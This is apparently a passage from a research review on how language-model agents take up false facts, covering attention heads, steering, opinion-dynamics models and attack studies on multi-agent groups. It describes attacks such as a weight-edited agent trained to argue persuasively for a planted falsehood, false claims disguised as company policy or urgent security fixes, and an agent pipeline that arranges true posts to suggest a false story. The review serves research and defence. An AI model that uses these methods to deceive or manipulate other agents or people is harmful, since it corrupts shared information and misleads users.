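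Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced the steps in which these heads act. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, early feed-forward layers enrich the prompt's word vectors. Attention then carries the question to the last token, and in later blocks memory heads bring in the remembered answer while context heads bring in the stated one. By removing selected heads in eight models, the team raised the share of answers based on memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the share based on context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

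They also gave GPT-2 XL a true and a false statement together. Its answer matched its memory 97.6% of the time, but it produced that answer by copying the true statement rather than recalling the fact. A single correct message may therefore help a model by giving it something to copy, even if the model has already memorized the answer.

Memory heads, however, suppress the copying of text from the prompt whether it is true or false. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated earlier experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, and then put true statements in the prompt. Strengthening the memory heads suppressed the copying of those too. The heads had favoured the true answer in earlier tests because the statements in the prompt were false. Their effect also varied with the subject of the question.

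### Heads that switch roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found a deeper problem with sorting heads into two kinds, which is that the same head can have opposite effects depending on how a false fact is presented. They gave Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, the same false capitals either in one sentence or in a coherent passage. They then took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer in the one-sentence version. With the passage, removing two of these heads lowered that probability. Removing one of those two raised it by 13 percentage points with the sentence but lowered it by 17 with the passage.

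A head's effect depends on what earlier blocks pass to it, so interventions can also interfere with one another. In the passage version, removing the most useful head raised the true answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12. Removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

Their alternative, JuICE, uses only heads that help in every kind of conflict tested. It runs the model once to record these heads' outputs, then again with scaled copies of those outputs added. Across six kinds of fact, Gemma-2b gave the true answer after a false passage in 0.2% of cases without JuICE and 73.4% with it. Its accuracy without any false text was 78.1%.

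The last two figures show that a model that repeats a false passage almost every time still has the correct fact, since adjusting a few attention heads restores nearly all of its usual accuracy. The passage overrides the fact only in that context, which could explain why an agent that repeats a claim in discussion may drop it when questioned alone.

### How much depends on wording and repetition

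*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026) repeated the experiment with capitals on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models tended to rely more on memory (a rank correlation of 0.53). Yu and colleagues had also found that models hold on more firmly to facts about countries mentioned often in training text. This pattern was clear in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B.

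The wording of the question had a far greater effect. After the same false sentence, Qwen3-14B never favoured the remembered capital when the prompt continued in the form "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", but favoured it 95% of the time when the prompt continued in the form "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A single adoption rate therefore cannot describe the model, and differences between studies that used different prompts may come from their question formats.

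Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage made all 31 models follow the context more, with a median rise of 19 percentage points. Stating the false sentence twice made Pythia models of every size favour it in 85% to 97% of cases, even though the second copy contained no new evidence. However, Fouilhé and colleagues tested repetition only in the Pythia family, whose models are old and had relatively little training.

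### Steering between memory and context

Instead of adjusting particular heads, researchers can add a fixed vector to the model's running vector. This is called steering, and the fixed vector is a steering direction. Lou, Hu and colleagues, in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (October 2026), obtained one by running questions with and without a contradicting passage, averaging the vectors at the last token in each case, and subtracting one average from the other:

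h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's vector in one chosen block and v is the difference. A positive α pushes the model towards memory and a negative one towards the context. These are the results on Longpre and colleagues' passages with swapped names, without and with steering:

| Model | Remembered answers, steering towards memory | Passage's answers, steering towards context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
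| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

The direction also worked on other datasets, though very unevenly. In Llama, it raised the share of remembered answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on the dataset that Li, Chen and Tong had built, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact. Steering towards memory also lowered accuracy on questions that the model had answered perfectly without a passage, to between 81% and 98% depending on the dataset.

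Lou and colleagues report that steering towards the context improves the use of retrieved documents. Their largest gain for Llama, from 62% to 82%, came on a test that supplies deliberately false documents and counts following them as success. On that test, steering therefore increased Llama's adoption of false facts by 20 percentage points.

It is also doubtful that the direction represents a choice between sources. The two sets of prompts differ both in whether there is a passage and in whether there is a conflict. A direction built from irrelevant passages instead still raised the share of remembered answers on the Li dataset from 15.9% to 74.0%, compared with 86.5% for the direction built from conflicts. Much of the effect may come from making the model act as if there were no passage.

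A method that pushes a model towards one answer may work by a route that the model does not normally use. To address this, Shih, Winnicki and Cao used only internal values that arise naturally in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (September 2026). They gave Qwen, Llama and OLMo models the same false claim worded with more or less authority, such as "The grass is definitely purple" and "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". One Qwen model followed the first kind of statement 90% of the time and the second 14%. The team took the direction that separated strong from weak wording in true claims, then swapped the model's values along that direction between pairs of prompts containing false claims.

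The swaps closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while swaps along random directions had almost no effect. Each percentage is the sum of the effects of swapping both ways, so in Qwen each swap alone moved the answers by about a third of the gap. The results are still good evidence that the unaltered model uses this information when it chooses an answer. But on questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from questions about colours closed only 9% of the gap, while one learned from questions about materials closed 57%. This makes a universal switch between memory and context less likely, despite the broader transfer that Lou and colleagues found.

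Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered the Qwen model's behaviour by only about one percentage point, although citing a source or claiming a consensus did have an effect. Du and colleagues, however, found that "might be" made a claim less persuasive, so an agent's expressed confidence may matter only for some models and phrasings.

### What training might explain

Researchers and commentators offer several explanations for why models learn to follow the text they read. The first is based on the pretraining objective, which is to minimise −log p(next token | all earlier tokens). This objective rewards predicting how the text continues, whether or not the text is true. A name that has just occurred in a document is likely to occur again, so copying it often improves the prediction.

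Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that this objective by itself makes models adapt to their context, especially when the training text comes from many sources with different regularities. They confirmed their predictions on artificial sequences. Li, Chen and Tong reach a related result for a tiny transformer that learns two tasks, recalling a fact about a subject and copying the word that followed an earlier cue. Under simplifying assumptions, training produces one head that does both. When a prompt contains both a subject and a cue, the model recalls the fact if

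exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

and copies otherwise. C₁ and C₂ measure how strongly the head attends to the cue and to the subject, and C₃ and C₄ how strongly it turns each into an answer. Training sets these strengths, partly through how many examples of each task the model receives. A conflict can therefore arise in a model that nobody trained to trust documents. It remains a conjecture that the same process explains why a large model accepts a polished false article, since neither study tested that.

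A second explanation is that later training rewards answers that stay faithful to supplied text. Longpre and colleagues showed that training a model on passages with swapped names can make it rely more on the supplied text. However, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites a finding by Goyal and colleagues that further training on questions whose answers a model has already learned makes it rely more on memory.

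It is much less clear whether developers' usual training pushes models towards the context. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three datasets for teaching models to follow instructions and found that few of the instructions depended on supplied text. It suggests that models trained on these datasets learn to give the user's text less weight, whereas the explanation depends on their giving it more.

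Fouilhé and colleagues provide the most direct test, because they compared models before and after this later training. Reliance on memory fell by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3. In Ministral-3, it rose by 20.9 points in the instruction-following version and fell by 5.0 in the reasoning version. Later training therefore probably doesn't have the same effect on every model, although the figures might differ in ordinary use because the tests used plain text without the formatting that chat models normally receive.

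The third explanation is that training on human ratings teaches models to agree with their users, and that this tendency carries over to whatever else they read. This is the least tested of the three. None of these experiments separates the effect of rewarding agreement from the effects of the rest of later training. A proper test would train two copies of one base model, differing only in that reward, and give both the same false document, once as the user's own opinion and once as a page the user found.

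## Mathematical models of how a false belief spreads in a group

When agents exchange messages over several rounds, a small tendency to accept false claims can grow or die out. Researchers can predict which will happen using mathematical models of opinion, most of which were developed to describe people. Each assumes a rule for how agents respond to one another, so its predictions hold for language model agents only to the extent that those agents follow the rule.

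### Repeated averaging

In the model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent holds an opinion between 0 and 1, here the probability it gives to a false claim. In every round it replaces that opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it can see, including its own:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

The weight w_ij is how much agent i listens to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

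Suppose three agents update their beliefs each round by averaging all three beliefs, including their own, with equal weight. One starts out certain of the false claim (1) and the other two reject it (0). If all three update, they reach 1/3 after one round and stay there. If the first agent never changes its mind, the other two move to (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3, then to (1 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3 = 5/9, then to 19/27, and gradually approach 1. After t rounds they are (2/3)^t away from 1, so they pass 0.99 in the twelfth round.

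Adding honest agents only slows this down. In a group of ten with one stubborn member, the others' distance from its opinion shrinks by a tenth per round, and they pass 50% in the seventh round instead of the second. The stubborn agent offers no new evidence after its first message. The others still move toward its opinion because they count it again every round and nothing ties them to the evidence they started with.

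### When one stubborn agent takes over

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, use an extension by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen in which agents keep some attachment to their starting beliefs:

b_i(t+1) = γs_i + (1 − γ)[αb_i(t) + (1 − α) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)]

Here s_i is the agent's starting belief, γ is its attachment to that belief, and α is its reluctance to revise its current opinion. Together they determine how susceptible the agent is to its peers:

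ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − α + γα)

An honest agent settles on a weighted average of its starting belief (weight 1 − ψ) and its peers' opinions (weight ψ). If γ is zero, then ψ is 1 and a single fully stubborn agent converts everyone, as in the example above. If γ is above zero, the group settles on a compromise. Abedini and colleagues consider an attacker to have taken over when its starting belief accounts for more than half of the group's average final opinion.

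The conditions for this depend on the attacker's position in the network. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which do not communicate directly with each other. In the table, N is the number of agents and w is the weight that agents in direct contact with the attacker give it among their peers. The third column gives a worked example, and the last gives the average success rate that Abedini and colleagues measured with six agents.

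| Attacker's position | Condition for takeover | Example: N = 6, ψ = 0.6 | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | ψ > (N − 2) / (2(N − 1)) | Met, since 0.6 > 0.4 | 65% |
| Group where everyone hears everyone | w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ) / (Nψ) | w above 44% | 33% |
| Edge of a star | w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ²) / (2ψ + (N − 2)ψ²) | w above 97% | 24% |

Adding a seventh agent raises the last threshold in the example above 100%, so an attacker at the edge can no longer take over the group. An attacker at the centre can take over a group of any size if ψ is above one half.

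In the experiments, the attacker received a random wrong answer as its own belief and instructions to keep defending it and rebut the others, so it combined features of a misinformed and a deceptive agent. The groups answered questions about common sense and choosing software tools, and every agent reported a probability for each option over ten rounds. The team tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The success rate is the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker.

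The researchers fitted the equation to the beliefs the agents reported; the agents did not calculate these averages. The equation explained 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the language model and the questions. When fitted only to the rounds up to the seventh, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. The fit is good, but these figures make it look slightly better than it is. Opinions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, which makes the last rounds easier to predict, and the prompts told agents how agreeable to be, which is one of the quantities in the equation.

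The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany publicised the research in September 2026, six months after the paper came out. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Samira Abedini says that earlier work compared the first and last rounds of an attack, while the team wanted to know what happens in between.

One of the paper's recommendations, adding honest agents, depends on those agents starting with sound beliefs. Shehata and Li (2026) report that this condition can fail in groups dominated by closely related models. In 36 experiments with 12,804 runs, adding agents to check the logic made errors more stable. Agents that share a blind spot count toward the average but don't correct it.

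### Where language models do not average

Under averaging, an agent's new opinion always lies between the opinions it has seen. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested this on eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights. Each prompt presented one probability for a claim as the model's own earlier answer, then reported another agent's probability. Dhayalkar calculated the revised opinion from the probabilities the model gave to each possible digit of its new answer.

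Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of revised opinions fell outside the range between the two earlier opinions. Some of this was drift that also occurred without a message from another agent, and allowing for this drift reduced the figure to 4% to 38%. When the two opinions were at least 30 percentage points apart, models moved away from the other agent's opinion in 5% to 24% of cases, which no average with non-negative weights can produce.

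Drift can matter more than the agents' starting opinions. If drift raises the group's average probability by 2 percentage points each round, a group that starts at 30% reaches 100% after 35 rounds, and one that starts at 70% does so after 15. In real groups of twelve agents, the final average probability given to false claims was 73% for Qwen2.5-7B and 14% for Llama-3.1-8B. Changing who could hear whom changed a model's final average by at most 11 percentage points, while switching models changed it by up to 82.

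Dhayalkar's groups of twelve had no attacker, which seems to explain why this result differs from the strong effect of position that Abedini and colleagues found. An attacker at the centre of a star reaches every other agent directly and controls what passes between them, and rearranging honest agents has no comparable effect. Dhayalkar also added stubborn agents to simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measured responses. Even when the stubborn agents made up a tenth of the population, they moved its average opinion by at most 15 percentage points and mainly prevented agreement. However, they only stated a probability in a fixed form of words, while Abedini's attacker argued for its answer.

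### Information cascades

In averaging models, agents are careless about evidence. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee's *A simple model of herd behavior* and a theory of fads and fashions by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that careful reasoners can also go wrong together. In both models, people decide one after another and see what earlier people chose, but not why.

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each agent has a private clue that is right two times out of three. The first agent follows its clue, so the second can infer that clue from the first agent's choice. If the second agent's own clue disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and we assume it follows its own clue. Now suppose both clues are wrong, so both agents accept a false claim. The third agent infers two clues in favour of the claim, which together make the odds 2 × 2 = 4 to 1 that it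 is true. If its own clue points the other way, the odds are still 2 to 1 in favour, so it accepts the claim whatever its clue. The fourth agent therefore can't infer the third agent's clue from its choice and is in the same position as the third, as is every later agent, so they all rationally ignore their own clues.

The first two clues are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. Otherwise they cancel out and the process starts again. In the long run, the group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability (1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 20%. That is better than the 33% error rate of one agent alone, but the majority of 101 agents' pooled clues would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. Even when a thousand agents follow such a cascade, their choices are based on only two clues, so publicly showing two contrary clues would make both answers equally likely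 again.

Language model agents usually give reasons, and often they can inspect the evidence themselves. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), agents working on software shared a message board. When one posted a diagnosis, the others typically checked the relevant source code or test before endorsing it or changing course. When agents do this, the assumption that the cascade depends on does not hold.

However, sharing reasons can also make a group less accurate. *POIROT* (2026) asked agents to vote on which member of their group had caused a failure, either independently or after reading each agent's assessment of its own work. Reading the assessments made unanimous votes more common in all nine combinations of model and test. On a test with financial trading agents, it lowered the group's accuracy by 49 percentage points with both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS 120B. With GPT-OSS 20B, the share of individual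 votes that were exactly right rose from 31% to 35%, but the group's accuracy fell by 13 points. Combining votes helps less when agents make the same mistakes, as these agents had begun to do.

### Herding in large populations

In the 2006 Music Lab experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people choose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets, some of which showed how often others had downloaded each song. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the experiment for 13 language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Each agent saw 48 new song titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some populations, agents also saw how many recommendations each song had so far, and in some of these the most recommended songs came first in the list. For each model, one population of 1,440 agents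 chose without seeing the counts, and sixteen populations of 720 agents each saw them.

For all 13 models, when the list was ordered by popularity, the recommendations of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the independent population did. An agent could recommend only songs it had chosen to read, so an unpopular song often had no chance of being recommended. A correct but unpopular answer could be overlooked in the same way if agents check only claims that others have already endorsed.

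Music Lab's participants tended to correct such early accidents. In 15 of their 16 markets with visible counts, popularity followed the songs' appeal more closely in the second half than in the first. Among the language models, this change varied in direction and averaged close to zero when songs were listed by popularity. The cascade model allows new evidence to overturn an agreement based on little evidence, but these agents corrected early accidents much less reliably than people did, even though they could read the lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues caution that the comparison is only rough, because people listened to songs and downloaded them, while agents read lyrics and recommended them.

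Models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less. When songs appeared in order of popularity, the rank correlation between score and distance from independent choices was −0.85. By contrast, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that models with at least 70 billion weights agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors, while small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. But agreement alone is weak evidence of a cascade, because large models may reach the same conclusion independently. The independent populations in the song experiment make it possible to distinguish these cases, which is a reason to give its result more weight.

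Giordano De Marzo and colleagues studied a simpler choice in *Science Advances* in 2026. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports that the researchers gave each agent one of two meaningless options, then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it the other agents' current choices and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instructions to agree. Most of the ten models tended to adopt the more popular option. The researchers described the strength of each model's tendency with one number, the majority force, using mathematics that also describes how atoms in a magnet line up.

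Averaging would leave a group that starts 60 to 40 at a compromise between the options, whereas a majority force drives it towards unanimity. This force fails to produce agreement above a certain group size, which was about 30 for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. Neither option was right, so the experiment shows that agents follow a majority when they have no other basis for choosing, but not whether they would give up a known fact to do so. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that peer pressure can also make models adopt wrong answers, including on a simple visual test that they pass when alone.

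The number of agents can change which option a group settles on. Ariel Flint and colleagues paired agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same word. According to a summary by NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, some populations settled on a word that their members disfavoured when alone, and outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. The population size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. Results from a test with three or four agents may therefore not apply to a system with hundreds.

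### Counting one report several times

Agents can also misjudge evidence without following a majority. If a claim again has prior odds of 1 to 9, and a report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the report raises the odds to 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, a probability of 25%.

Now suppose that five agents read this report and pass it on, and that a sixth receives only their messages. If it takes them for five independent reports, it multiplies the odds by three five times:

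1/9 × 3⁵ = 243/9 = 27

That is a probability of 27/28, or about 96%. If the five agents would have repeated the report whether or not it was true, the correct probability is still 25%, because each relay has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Relays do carry some information if the agents check what they pass on. Suppose each agent always passes on a true report, but independently catches and drops a false one a fifth of the time. Each relay is then 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the sixth agent knows that all five read the report and none dropped it, the odds that the claim is true are 1/3 × 1.25⁵, or about 1, which is a probability of about 50%. The correct probability depends on how much checking each agent did, which the sixth agent cannot tell from the message alone.

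*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes this problem in agents that read a shared feed. The pieces of evidence were true, but the connection between them was not established. The agents accepted rumours more than half the time, whether the group took a majority vote or a judge reviewed the discussion, even though the judge could see the original material. Several agents could explain the rumour in different words while relying on the same unsupported step, so the variety in their arguments did not indicate independence.

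### The propagation model in *From Spark to Fire*

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim somewhat like an infection. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has done so by round t. The model then gives

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π_j (1 − βa_ij s_j(t))]

Here a_ij is 1 if agent i receives agent j's messages and 0 if not, β is the probability that one message from an agent holding the claim persuades the recipient, and δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim. The product Π_j is the probability that no incoming message persuades the agent. With β = 0.3, three messages from agents holding the claim persuade the recipient with probability 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%. The model thus assumes that agents double count, since it treats three messages as three separate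 chances to persuade even if they all come from one source.

When few agents hold the claim, it tends to grow if

βρ(A) > δ

The spectral radius ρ(A) measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. It is 5 for six agents that all exchange messages with each other, and √5, or about 2.2, for a two-way star of six. With β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the claim grows in the first group, where βρ(A) = 1.0 is greater than δ, and dies out in the second, where βρ(A) ≈ 0.45 is less than δ.

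The condition never predicts growth in a chain where messages only go forward, because ρ(A) is zero. Yet the claim still travels from the first agent to the last if β is high and agents rarely drop it. When a report passes through a fixed series of roles, what matters is whether the claim reaches the end.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues fitted the equation to groups with several layouts, and it followed the average spread closely. They also tested six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents. When they put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's system instructions, every agent adopted it in five of the six frameworks. This test is severe because agents are supposed to trust those instructions. In two star-shaped frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, a false claim that started with the central agent reached every agent. One that started at the edge reached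 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The central position also had more effect than the edge in the stubborn-agent experiments, but the gap there was smaller.

The paper also claims that errors become harder to correct over time, but its evidence for this is weak. It measures the amount of false material produced before somebody intervenes, which rose from 1.0 rounds when the intervention came at step 2 to 3.9 rounds at step 6. This amount would rise with any delay, even if the agents accepted a late correction immediately.

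In the single-error attack, the researchers inserted one false claim into the agents' ordinary messages at the start and checked whether the final product contained or relied on it. They stated the claim alone, presented it as company policy or as verified by an administrator, or presented it as an urgent security fix. These are the success rates for three kinds of task: general knowledge, data analysis, and problems with strict rules.

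| Framework | Layout | Bare claim | Claim as policy | Claim as security fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 0–3% | 85–97% | 100% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 5–47% | 98–100% | 77–97% |
| AutoGen | All connected | 0–5% | 95–100% | 98–100% |
| Camel | All connected | 0% | 100% | 98–100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 0–3% | 32–52% | 33–47% |
| LangGraph | Star | 0–12% | 100% | 98–100% |

A bare falsehood mostly failed. A single error can bring down a whole group, as is commonly said, but it usually has to come with false authority or urgency. These cues can also work partly as instructions, since an agent that reads "per company policy" may comply without judging whether the claim is true.

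The table also shows a limit on what the equation can predict in advance. Each framework's network stayed the same across its row, but the success rate often went from almost zero to almost 100%. The model can describe this only after the fact, as a change in β. CrewAI and LangGraph have the same star layout, yet the disguised claims succeeded at least about twice as often in LangGraph. To forecast how a particular falsehood will spread, a designer would therefore have to measure how the agents respond to that kind of message, in the wording an attacker or a mistaken colleague would use.

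## Attack experiments that plant a false fact in a group of agents

To measure how readily agents persuade one another, researchers have planted a false fact in a group and counted the agents that repeat it. These attacks show how far a falsehood can spread when someone deliberately promotes it, but not how often falsehoods spread by accident. A high count is evidence against collaboration only if the same model accepts the claim less often when it works alone.

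### An altered agent in a group chat

Gu and colleagues had already shown that one manipulated image, placed in a single agent's memory, could infect a whole population of agents that talked in pairs. Ju and colleagues studied the spread of false facts in group chat instead. They imagine a platform that hosts agents from many developers, one of whom is an attacker. The attacker fully controls one agent's weights until uploading it. The platform then writes all the prompts and gives every agent the same kind of harmless instruction, which is to play a randomly assigned character and discuss a topic. Because the attacker can't prompt the agent to lie, the weights must contain both the false fact and the habit of arguing for it.

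Ju and colleagues first trained the agent to be persuasive. They had it answer each question twice, once at length with supporting evidence and once briefly, and trained it to prefer the long answers, whether or not the evidence was real. They then changed one fact in its weights using ROME, an editing method by Meng and colleagues.

The false facts came from two collections, CounterFact and zsRE, with 1,000 from each. For example, the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays football in CounterFact, and Bernard Rubin dies of stomach cancer instead of tuberculosis in zsRE. GPT-4 also wrote a "toxic" version of each collection, in which Lofton is a beggar and Rubin dies of a drug overdose.

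Before putting any agents together, Ju and colleagues tested how unaltered models respond to these claims alone. They asked each question with no other text, then with the bare false answer, and then with false evidence that the model itself had written. In the group experiment, one altered and four unaltered agents, all running the same model, talked for three rounds, and the altered agent always spoke first. These are the shares of CounterFact questions that received the false answer:

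| | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model alone, question only | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Unaltered model alone, after a bare false claim | 47.7% | 75.7% | 96.0% |
| Unaltered model alone, after evidence it wrote itself | 87.1% | 90.6% | 96.7% |
| Altered agent in the group | 62.7% | 79.5% | 61.7% |
| Unaltered agents in the group | 42.3% | 38.4% | 50.9% |

Adding evidence to the false claim made a large difference to Vicuna but almost none to Gemma, which accepted nearly any false claim. On zsRE, Llama gave the false answer slightly less often with evidence (85.9%) than after the bare claim (87.4%). On CounterFact, evidence written by GPT-4 worked only a little better than evidence the models wrote themselves, so an attacker doesn't need a strong model to produce it.

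One altered agent in the group led unaltered agents to the false answer in 38% to 51% of cases on CounterFact and 22% to 43% on zsRE. Adoption rose as the conversation went on. Adoption was lower, at 27% to 32%, when Ju and colleagues reworded the CounterFact questions, so some agents had picked up an answer to one form of the question without applying it to another. The persuasion training raised adoption from 23% to 42% for Vicuna, but by less than four percentage points for the other two models.

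These results show that a fact edited into one agent can spread to unaltered agents, but not that conversation makes an agent more likely to accept a false claim. Every model adopted the false fact less often in the group than when it read the bare claim alone. One reason is that the altered agent didn't always give the false answer. If we assume that the others adopted it only in chats where the altered agent also gave it, they did so in roughly 67% of such chats for Vicuna, 48% for Llama and 82% for Gemma. These rates are still lower than when the same models read the claim alone with supporting evidence. The unaltered agents could also read each other's correct answers.

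The altered Vicuna agent gave the false answer 98.6% of the time when alone but 62.7% of the time in the group, and the altered Gemma agent's rate fell from 93.4% to 61.7%. The honest agents may also have persuaded the altered agents to drop the false fact, or the edit may have worked less well in the middle of a long chat than after a plain question.

The adoption rates are probably somewhat too high. After the bare claim, Llama gave the true answer in 37.8% of cases and the false one in 75.7%. These add up to 113.5%, so at least 13.5% of the replies must have counted as both. A scoring method that looks for the false answer in the reply could count "some say football, but Lofton played baseball" as adoption, even though the agent rejected the false claim.

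### Toxic facts

Toxic facts spread much less. Unaltered agents gave the toxic answer in 15% to 18% of cases on the CounterFact version and 10% to 11% on the zsRE version. Ju and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' safety training.

That may be part of the explanation, but the altered agent also gave the toxic CounterFact answer only 25% to 37% of the time in the group, so the other agents had fewer chances to adopt it. The others gave that answer at 41% to 73% of the altered agent's own rate, not very far below the 48% to 82% for ordinary false facts.

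Many of the toxic items are also nonsense. One places Aconcagua, a mountain in the Andes, in "dumpster diving". In another, Mollweide's formula, a result in trigonometry, is named after a street sweeper. A third, which replaces English with Tagalog as a language of the Philippines, is neither toxic nor really false. Models in *ClashEval* also rejected absurd values more often than plausible ones, so the low adoption may be due to absurdity as much as to harmfulness. A dangerous but believable claim, such as a wrong dose, could well spread like the ordinary false facts.

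### Group size and speaking order

Ju and colleagues varied the group size in tests of Vicuna on CounterFact. Adoption of the false fact was 45.8% with one unaltered agent, 41.2% with two, 42.3% with four and 28.8% with nine. Each agent was thus somewhat less likely to adopt it in a larger group, but the average number of agents that gave the false answer still rose, from about 0.5 with one unaltered agent to 1.7 with four and 2.6 with nine. The lower share would help a system that takes a majority vote, but if any agent can act on its own or save a note for later, a larger group has more agents that might do harm.

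The order of speaking had a larger and less regular effect:

| Altered agent speaks | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42.3% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| In random order | 48.7% | 56.6% | 55.6% |
| Last | 31.2% | 49.5% | 21.9% |

Ju and colleagues suggest that speaking first lets the altered agent frame the discussion. This fits the results for Vicuna and Gemma, but Llama adopted the false fact more often when the altered agent spoke last. They also suggest, without testing this, that a random speaking order keeps the other agents from becoming consistently sceptical of one speaker. The altered agent always spoke first in the main experiment, so that experiment's figures are not the worst case for any of the three models.

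### What remains in the saved chat

After the chats, Ju and colleagues cut each one into 15 pieces, one per agent per round, and stored them in a searchable collection with pieces from chats about other facts. An unaltered agent then answered the question outside the chat room, with only the most relevant pieces as context.

On CounterFact, it gave the false answer in 27% to 51% of cases, depending on the model and whether it retrieved one, three, five or ten pieces. That is close to the rate during the chats. The rate was 19% to 32% on zsRE and 2% to 23% on the toxic collections. Retrieving ten pieces instead of one raised the share of false CounterFact answers from 27.0% to 40.5% for Vicuna and from 38.5% to 50.7% for Gemma, but didn't change it for Llama.

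Ju and colleagues describe this as a second hop, in which honest agents that have taken up the false fact pass it on to later agents. The test cannot distinguish a second hop from a third or a tenth. It also cannot show that honest agents passed the fact on at all, because the collection included the altered agent's own messages, and if the search returned one of those, the later agent was reading the attacker's text directly. Removing those messages before the test would have separated the two routes. In either case, an operator who disconnects the altered agent but keeps its chats has not removed the false fact.

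### How much the study supports

All three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Current models may not so readily accept a claim about a well-known athlete given without evidence. The newer experiments below include several current models.

Ju and colleagues also report that the attack leaves an agent's general abilities intact, so a routine test would not expose it. They measured this with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects. Vicuna's score stayed at 48.5% and Llama's at 66.6%, which is good evidence for those two. Gemma's stayed at 13.7%, but random guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Gemma was probably failing to answer in the required form, so its score could hardly have revealed any damage. There are signs of damage in the group results, where unaltered Gemma agents answered 20% of questions about related subjects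 correctly, down from 32% when alone. Llama agents improved from 37% to 54%.

Ju and colleagues propose "guardian" agents that would check claims during the chat, but they did not test any defence. They also assume that the attacker can alter model weights, which is a strong assumption. Two studies from 2026 examine how much an attacker can do without altering weights.

### True posts that suggest a false story

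*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also tries to avoid false statements. Its attack relies on readers assuming a connection between separate posts, as film viewers do when they see two unrelated shots in a row. During the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, the gunmen killed journalists inside the building before Ahmed Merabet, a police officer on patrol nearby, confronted them. A reader who sees several posts about the patrol and the confrontation, and then one about Merabet's death, may conclude that he was the first victim, although no post says so.

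Three language model agents prepare such a sequence. A Writer drafts an account from true posts that favours the false story. An Editor breaks the account into separate posts and arranges them so that the order suggests the missing link. A Director plays the part of the target reader, checks the posts against the originals and sends drafts back until they are convincing enough. Accounts that seem unrelated then publish the posts. Formally, the team looks for the sequence

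S* = argmax P(H | S), with every post in S true

where H is the false story and P(H | S) is the probability that a reader gives it after seeing the sequence S.

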